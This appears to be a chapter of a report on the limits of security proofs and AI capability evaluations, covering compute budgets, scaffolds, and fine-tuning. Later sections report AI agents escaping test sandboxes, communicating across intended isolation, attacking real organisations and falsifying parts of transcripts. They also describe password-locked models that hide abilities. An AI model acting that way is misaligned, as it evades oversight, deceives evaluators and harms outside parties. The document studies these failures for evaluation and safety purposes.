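Safety margins are open to the same objection, because a designer can defend any extra step by saying it might help one day. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a precaution should make an observable difference. Including the public key in a signed message passes this test, because anyone can check that it stops Bob's attack. It also adds little work. Herley worries more about precautions that demand repeated human effort than about the one-time work of analysing and implementing a method.

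Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, quote Krawczyk's argument that no measurement can show attacks on a scheme to be infeasible, so a formal model is needed. They agree about measurement but reply that formal reasoning can't show it for a real system either. A proof applies to a mathematical system, and only observation can establish how closely a real one resembles it. Similarly, Newton's equations don't establish when it is reasonable to ignore air resistance, as it may be for a falling brick but not for a feather.

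They still see an important use for proofs in concentrating doubt on the assumptions. Diffie-Hellman key exchange relies on a few well-understood assumptions. After reports that the NSA had found a way to break it in practice, researchers could use that short list to work out where the weakness might lie. Without a proof, they would have had many more possibilities to consider.

*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) proposes a way to narrow the gap between a proof and a real system. It draws on Karl Popper, who thought scientific theories improve through attempts to refute them, and Imre Lakatos, who thought the same of mathematical theorems. Researchers would look for evidence against a security claim, correct both the system and the method that failed to find the flaw, and start again.

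His clearest example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers proved that its 8,700 lines of code keep information confidential, using a proof of about 200,000 lines. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that programs could infer secrets from small timing differences that arise when processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. The proof had not covered timing. Researchers now know that a confidential system also needs running times that don't depend on its secrets, but they still have to define this requirement precisely enough to check. Spectre exploits only one of several processor features that can cause timing differences.

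Böhme's method describes well how cryptographers repaired the SSH definition, but it doesn't guarantee that repairs will ever be complete. Böhme says we should assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. And while a mathematician who finds a counterexample will normally publish it, an attacker may keep it secret and use it.

### When the hard problem gets easier

In 2026, AI models found several weaknesses in cryptographic assumptions. These failures fall inside the formal adversary model, because the attacker does only what the definition allows but has a better algorithm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US signature standard meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic researchers found the attack with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published it in July. According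 to CyberScoop, it exploits a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure and halves the effective strength of its keys. HAWK would need keys twice as long, which would remove much of its appeal. The security vendor Qtonic Quantum reports that HAWK had been open to public scrutiny since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, though Anthropic had told them about it in June.

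A more general result followed in November. HAWK and several other schemes rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that many practical schemes use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. The best practical attacks ignore this structure, so cryptographers have treated structured lattices as no easier to break than ordinary ones. Anthropic's new algorithm exploits the structure and makes the problem much easier than experts had believed, on a quantum computer and for extremely large lattices of a certain type.

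The type includes the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the current US standards for key agreement and digital signatures that resist quantum computers. Web browsers and the messaging services Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers according to *What AI Cannot Solve*, examined the result. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard and needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks.

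This is possible because the result describes how the cost grows. Let n be the size of each structured part of the lattice. If the number of parts stays fixed, the running time is roughly

n^(c · log₂ n),

where c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. This grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ, but the constant matters a great deal at practical sizes. Both standards use n = 256. With c = 1 the formula gives 2⁶⁴ steps, and with c = 16 it gives 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG estimates that even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding parts while keeping n the same, so they don't grow in the way that favours the attack.

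Koblitz and Menezes had already criticised the claims people made for lattice proofs. One much-praised theorem shows that a method for solving typical instances of one lattice problem would also solve the hardest instances of another. Chris Peikert called such results a "hard-and-fast guarantee". But Koblitz, Menezes and colleagues calculated that, for one reasonable choice of parameters, solving the hardest instances this way would take 2⁵⁰⁴ times as long as solving the typical ones. With a gap that large, the theorem rules out no realistic attack. The November result shows another limit of these theorems, which is that the second problem may turn out to be easier than experts thought.

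The existing adversary model already includes such an attack, so a better model would not help against it. CIRG instead recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making schemes easy to replace. These are safety margins in Koblitz and Menezes's sense. They would do little against an attack outside the model, since a chip that leaks its key through power use may leak the keys of both combined schemes.

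Cryptography already in use may also have failed inside the model. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. If so, proofs that assume problems on those curves are hard remain correct but give less assurance than before. Koblitz and Menezes had written that confidence in such curves came from three decades of work on possible attacks.

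Failed attacks remain the main evidence that a problem is hard, and their value depends on who tried and how. Anthropic found no better attack running on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on schemes with unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for the unstructured schemes. It also asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each.

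## How much does measured AI capability rise with more computation?

A failed test of an AI model, like a failed attack on a cipher, is weak evidence if the testers gave up early. Someone who wants more from the model may be able to get it by paying for more test-time compute, without a new idea or special access. In a bounded capability claim, that compute is part of the budget b.

One way to use extra computation is to let the AI model work longer on a single attempt, so that it can explore, notice mistakes and recover from them. The other is to run many separate attempts, each starting from scratch, and keep the best result.

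### Many separate attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an evaluator who makes ten attempts will see none succeed about 90% of the time. Someone who makes a hundred attempts will see at least one success about 63% of the time. If an attempt costs $10, the average cost of a success is $1,000.

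Ten failures also leave a wide range of possible success rates, with a 95% upper limit of about 26%, compared with about 3% after a hundred failures. Even at 3%, a user who made a hundred attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in a hundred attempts is at most 5%, an evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false when the success rate is an average over many tasks. An AI model that averages 1% over a hundred tasks might always solve one task and never solve the other 99, in which case more attempts would add nothing. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, cites AlphaCode, an early programming system whose success rate rose from almost zero with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with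 a million. If all the problems had been equally hard, a system that solved 15% of them in 1,000 attempts would have solved practically all of them in a million.

Attempts at a single task can also share a cause of failure. If the test computer lacks a program that the AI model needs, all ten attempts fail, and together they provide little more evidence about the model's ability than one failure would. In a real attack, a defender who notices the early attempts may block the later ones.

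Extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a success, as a thief guessing passwords can when the right one opens the account. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on searching, coding, reasoning and using tools. More attempts made it likelier that at least one answer was right, but the models often failed to pick it out. METR also cites research from 2024 in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. Without an automatic check, the usual ways of choosing an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

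### One long attempt

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute (AISI) studied what happens when AI models can work far longer than usual. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks, using the same simple scaffold for all six. When an attempt grew too long for the model to process at once, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five times with only an acknowledgement that the answer had been received.

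The table compares results at the budgets evaluators usually allow with results at the larger budgets, averaged over the six models.

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
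| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only twelve problems, and the gain varied widely. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which discusses the same research, starts from a budget of 1 million tokens instead and reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks by 10 million tokens.

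AISI calls a plot of performance against computation a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is a lower bound on what the AI model can do. METR notes that a single score is enough when the curve levels off early. It also warns against treating the score partway through a long attempt as the result of a shorter test, because an AI model that is told its budget may plan differently.

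On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an AI model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it runs correctly. A model that writes medical advice has no similar way to check the advice.

This levelling off applies only to a single long attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same budget among ten shorter attempts and counted only the best one, the share of medical tasks with an answer above a fixed quality mark rose from 50% to 78%. A patient would benefit only if someone could identify the best of the ten answers.

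On Humanity's Last Exam, letting an AI model submit further answers added 25 points when it received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when it didn't. Someone testing an attack on a computer system often gets such feedback automatically, because the attack either works or doesn't.

Li and colleagues found less benefit from long attempts. They made AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, keep working until they had used up a set budget. Performance often improved at first, then levelled off, fluctuated or got worse. One reason was that the models abandoned correct answers.

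The two studies' results differ partly because they scored attempts differently. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, so their curves can never fall. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most of the tests. Their main scoring rule suits an evaluator worried about someone who can recognise a success, such as a working break-in. The results of Li and colleagues are a better guide for a user who has to trust the model's final answer.

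### Tasks that need tens of millions of tokens

Cybersecurity tests have given some of the clearest evidence that the usual budgets are too small. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private tests with much larger budgets than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of an AI model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That gain, about five and a half points per doubling, could move the model past a threshold that matters for safety.

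About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The EU's Code of Practice allows for a hostile non-state group with a million euros, which would pay for tens of thousands of such runs. But an evaluator's costs grow quickly, because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

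Newer AI models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Older models usually levelled off early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, so evaluators had some reason to think a small token budget was enough. McFadyen and colleagues later examined ten models on 71 of these tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Average performance across tasks rises smoothly with more computation, but performance on a single task changes more sharply. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues report in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an AI model needs to solve a given task varies over a fairly narrow range, so each increase in the token budget lets the model solve another group of tasks. They could distinguish successive generations of models using just 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens, but they found it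 hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

Tasks that take people longer also take AI models more tokens. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens used in a successful run on 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Token use varies considerably around this trend, and AISI has checked it only in these two fields. Where the trend holds, the longest tasks are the first to exceed a fixed token budget.

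The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No AI model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen no complete attack.

Three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on this test were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The researchers counted a model as levelled off if its score rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. More tokens don't always make up for missing skill. In later tests with the same limit, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps on average and then stalled.

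### How to divide a fixed budget

An evaluator with 100 million tokens must choose between one long attempt and several shorter ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied this choice on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. They ran four AI coding systems for up to 100 million tokens per attempt and tracked the best solution found so far.

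They needed a standard for how much extra computation ought to help, and simple probability provides one. Suppose one person keeps the best of n independent attempts and another keeps the best of m. If there are no ties, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first person wins with probability

n / (n + m).

The best of ten attempts therefore beats a single attempt about 91% of the time (10 out of 11), whatever the problem. Liu and colleagues could then test whether one attempt that ran ten times as long did better or worse than that.

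Several of the systems did better at first because they could build on their earlier work. The gains shrank as the attempts grew longer, and at the largest budgets starting over would have been more productive than continuing. Better solutions were still possible. In programming contests, the strongest human competitors kept improving for days and overtook AI systems that had levelled off within a day.

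On one packing problem, splitting the token budget into three medium-length attempts gave the best result. Liu and colleagues' ratings imply that this split would beat one long attempt about 82% of the time and ten short attempts about 89% of the time. The best split depends on the AI model and the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained less from separate attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A bounded capability claim that gives only a total number of tokens is therefore incomplete, because the model might achieve more if the same total were split differently.

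### Measuring progress with a fixed budget

Evaluators often describe AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* used a reliability of 80% and allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models on its narrow cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

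AISI later estimated that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. But another recent model's horizon also rose, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, which is well within the range of the tests.

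Progress looks faster when models are tested with a larger token budget, because newer AI models make better use of extra tokens. Suppose an older model has a horizon of one hour with either a small or a large budget, and a model released a year later has a horizon of two hours with the small budget and four with the large one. The horizon would double once in that year when measured with the small budget and twice with the large one. In its July 2026 analysis, AISI found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

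AISI had kept the limit low because, with no limit, the AI models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon, and because a fixed limit made models easier to compare. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks on every attempt even within the limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the tests could not show where its ability ended.

AISI has since built harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their misuse safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429,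 compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These costs show that a fixed budget can also exaggerate progress. If AISI had stopped each run after $200, at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs and at most five of GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs would have succeeded. The newer model would have looked more capable, although both can break into the network and the newer one just does it for less money.

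Tests with low compute budgets probably understate progress more often than they overstate it. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer AI models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably, while their token use fell less consistently.

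## How much do scaffolds, tools and network access change what an AI model can do?

More tokens let an AI model take more steps, but what it can do in each step depends on its scaffold, its tools and the systems it can reach. In a bounded capability claim, scaffolds and tools belong to the class of methods E, and network access is part of the access level a. Evaluators choose the scaffold and can compare several, but they tend to assume they know the access level. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that they had been wrong about it.

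### Early measurements

In March 2024 METR tried to estimate how much modest extra effort could improve an AI model's test results, so that evaluators would know how large a safety margin to leave. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering questions with the help of a web browser. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point performance had levelled off.

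With a very simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed 30% with the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had a fine-tuned copy of the model rate eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise an AI model's ability dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work.

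The 8-point gain may be too low, because METR left out several obvious techniques and could not retrain GPT-4 with full access to its weights. It may also be too high, because METR favoured tasks likely to show differences between its agents. METR also tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple scaffold with the same model, so an evaluator can easily lower a score by accident through the choice of scaffold.

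Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark tested whether AI models could find inputs that make small programs mishandle their memory. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically difficult and showed that it had missed much of what the models could do. Each model received a whole program and had to reply with only an answer, without writing out any reasoning or trying the answer first.

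The Project Naptime scaffold gave the model ordinary security research tools. The model could look through the code, run calculations, observe the program in a debugger and have its answer checked automatically. It also got up to 20 separate attempts. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the "buffer overflow" tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. A score of 1.00 means the model passed every challenge.

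These figures combine several changes. Glazunov and Brand also published the results for each step, so readers can separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of more attempts. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores.

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
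| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, the scaffold accounted for most of the improvement. On the memory corruption tests, Glazunov and Brand found that some programs had an easy way to crash that Meta had not intended, and the last row shows the scores after they removed it. There the scaffold alone and the extra attempts alone each raised the score from 0.26 to 0.32, but together they raised it to 0.55. Part of the original improvement came from a more reliable crash detector rather than the model. Before the easy crash was removed, the detector had doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score for a single attempt with Meta's prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32.

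Weaker models gained less on the buffer overflow tests. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime, probably because it could not combine the tools reliably. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, but 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence stating the task's aim. A model can therefore score low just because it has misunderstood what the evaluator wants.

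Glazunov and Brand did not think such tools were ready to affect the daily work of security researchers. But Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, described how the team's next system found an unreported flaw in the database software SQLite in late 2024, in time for the developers to fix it before release. By May 2026 AISI was reporting complete attacks on simulated networks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's finding that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The Naptime scores are now useful only for comparing two ways of testing the same model.

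### Three scaffolds on the same questions

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison with five recent AI models. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, allowed three attempts at each, and registered predictions before collecting the data.

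The baseline was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second scaffold divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, which could send an answer back for more work. In the third, the model wrote a full plan and then carried it out from a fresh start. The same AI model played every role. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions, excluding runs that a software fault interrupted.

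| AI model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the three Claude models matched that prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, so the strongest Claude model depended on the scaffold at least as much as the weakest.

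Missing runs make some of these numbers less certain. Starace planned 6,255 runs and completed 5,907. The 348 missing runs all used Claude models, and most were lost because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the connecting software could not handle. The gap for Opus falls to 14 points if the runs lost to this fault count as failures, and would be about 31 if they count as successes. The fault tended to occur after the software had trimmed earlier material from a long run, so the lost runs may have involved harder questions than average. In that case, the table overstates how well the two more elaborate scaffolds performed.

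The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while planner-actor-rater and plan-then-execute both had the same web search and text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the tools and the structure together, and the comparison between the other two is cleaner. On the harder questions, scores with those two scaffolds differed by 26 points for Haiku, about 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, so within this one family the stronger models depended less on how the scaffold organised the work. But Gemini, which is stronger than Haiku or Sonnet on this test, differed by 11 points and did better with the scaffold that suited Haiku worst. The prediction fails in the full comparison and is only partly supported by the cleaner one.

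Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, although the original plan had included it. The gaps may be different with reasoning switched on.

The choice of scaffold can change which model scores highest. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 7 points on the harder questions when both use ReAct, but Gemini leads by about 4 points when each model uses its best scaffold. The software fault affected neither model, and both completed every run.

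ReAct scored low even though, on the harder questions, it took the longest and averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 for the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 6 for plan-then-execute. After a tool error, it reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% for the other two. Starace suggests that a rater may catch mistakes and that a written plan may survive a failed step, but did not test either explanation.

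### Scaffolds that made little difference

METR measures time horizons mainly with two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions at each step and other copies rate them. Critics have asked whether commercial products would do better. Anthropic has tuned Claude Code for its models, and OpenAI has tuned Codex for its own. In February 2026 METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5.

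To see how much the results depended on chance, METR resampled its data many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR then gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the result barely changed.

One reason may be that people usually supervise these products, whereas METR's tasks had no human user. GPT-5 ended many runs in Codex by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step and submitted it anyway.

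METR thinks that small changes to both products could bring moderate gains, and that a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might do better there. It doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be substantial. The study found no sign that METR's plain scaffolds hold these two models back, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good.

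Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, did test for equality, but measured how safely AI models answer, not how much they can do. Gringras ran six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers.

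Gringras decided in advance to treat an average change of less than two percentage points as equivalent to no change. Two scaffolds met that standard, each lowering the average safety score by 0.8 points. One was a version of ReAct, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. A "map-reduce" scaffold lowered the score by 7.3 points. This scaffold splits a question into parts, has separate calls to the model answer them, and then combines the results.

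Most of the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions. When the map-reduce scaffold split these up, the prompts for the individual parts rarely included the answer options, so the models were in effect answering open-ended questions. Gringras therefore tested the effect of question format separately. Changing the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended raised the score by about 5 points on the bias benchmark and 20 on sycophancy. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so these differences may come from the measurement rather than the models' behaviour.

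When the question format stayed the same, a scaffold that showed the full question to every model call made almost no difference. Models gave 772 good answers to 1,100 multiple-choice questions with or without it. On the open-ended versions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

The effect differs widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19, so an evaluator who relied on the average would be wrong about both.

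### When a scaffold matters

A scaffold helps most when the task requires something the model otherwise lacks. Under Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo had no way to test a guess, and Naptime provided one. METR's simple 2024 agent could already run commands and see the results, so better tools and prompts added much less. Gringras's questions needed only one reply, and the ReAct version offered little beyond a calculator, a scratchpad and a way to search the question. The models called one of these tools in about a quarter of the runs.

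The model must also be able to use what it gets. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime on the buffer overflow tests, but it did gain on the memory corruption tests. Haiku did worse when it had to write a complete plan before seeing any results. A scaffold can also hurt performance by hiding information from the model, as the map-reduce design did with the answer options.

An evaluator should therefore start by giving the model suitable tools, room to reason, feedback from the task and a clear statement of the aim. A more elaborate scaffold may then add little, as METR found in both its studies, but the gains can still be large. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which greater elicitation effort raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of software tasks from 33% to 62%.

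Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, because a large difference in scores shows that the result is fragile. If the scores agree, the evaluator learns less, since a third scaffold might still do better.

### When the assumed access level is false

An evaluator can read a scaffold's code, but what a model can reach over a network depends on many machines and settings, some of which belong to other organisations. With an internet connection, a model can download tools, look up answers or attack systems unrelated to the test. Evaluators often prevent this by running the test in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment.

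On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber attack skills, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. OpenAI had regarded the setting as "a highly isolated environment", and its technical report describes the sandbox as separate from both the company's internal infrastructure and the public internet. The models also compromised parts of that infrastructure.

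OpenAI had also intended to isolate the agents (separate running copies of the models) from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others.

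This undermines other parts of the claim besides the access level. Agents that share their discoveries don't make independent attempts, so we can no longer calculate an upper limit from repeated failures in the usual way. A token limit on each run also no longer limits the computation behind a result, because one agent can build on the work of hundreds of others. The true budget b was therefore larger than the one stated in the bounded claim.

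According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs got around their isolation in May, finding ways to communicate and reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. OpenAI believes that pooling their work made the agents much more capable than any one of them might have been alone.

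This activity did not improve the agents' scores. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. METR found that many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. The final scores did not reflect the most important result, which was that the models could break into a real company. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so even the record of a test may need checking.

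After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open, so they did not have to break out of anything. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the open connection.

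In July Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure. It said the models had been looking for a hidden piece of information on a fictional target and, because the prompt ruled out internet access, mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of that explanation, saying the models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real and had interpreted it in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that it was real, Claude Mythos 5 usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

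OpenAI's models had a similar incident in tests run by Irregular, which had also assumed isolation. In a separate case, AISI deliberately gave models internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a human attacker would. AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the challenge's 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. OpenAI (2026) notes that the instructions did not tell the agents how they could and could not use the open internet.

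If a test environment has a network connection that the evaluator doesn't know about, a model's failure is still evidence that it can't do the task in isolation, because it could have used every method available there. A success is harder to interpret, because the evaluator has to study how the model succeeded to tell whether it would have done so without the connection. The connection also puts outsiders at risk, since developers run these tests without the usual safeguards on the assumption that nothing can get out of the test environment.

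Evaluators can test that assumption. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Reviewing runs afterwards is less reliable. Anthropic's July review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the company found them only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

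## What does fine-tuning reveal that prompting misses?

Unlike scaffolds, tools and extra tokens, fine-tuning changes an AI model's weights, and it can bring out abilities that none of the evaluator's prompts had shown. But evaluators seldom know a model's true ability, so they can't tell how much of it their methods have missed. To test the methods, some researchers have hidden a known ability in a model and checked which methods recover it.

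### Abilities behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They used the models' score with the password to measure how much ability there was to recover.

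The tasks included programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually restored performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

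Poor demonstrations limited how much hidden ability fine-tuning recovered, however many there were. Locked models trained on a weaker model's answers did better than that model but often scored well below what they achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Evaluators will have the same problem whenever a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could demonstrate the task.

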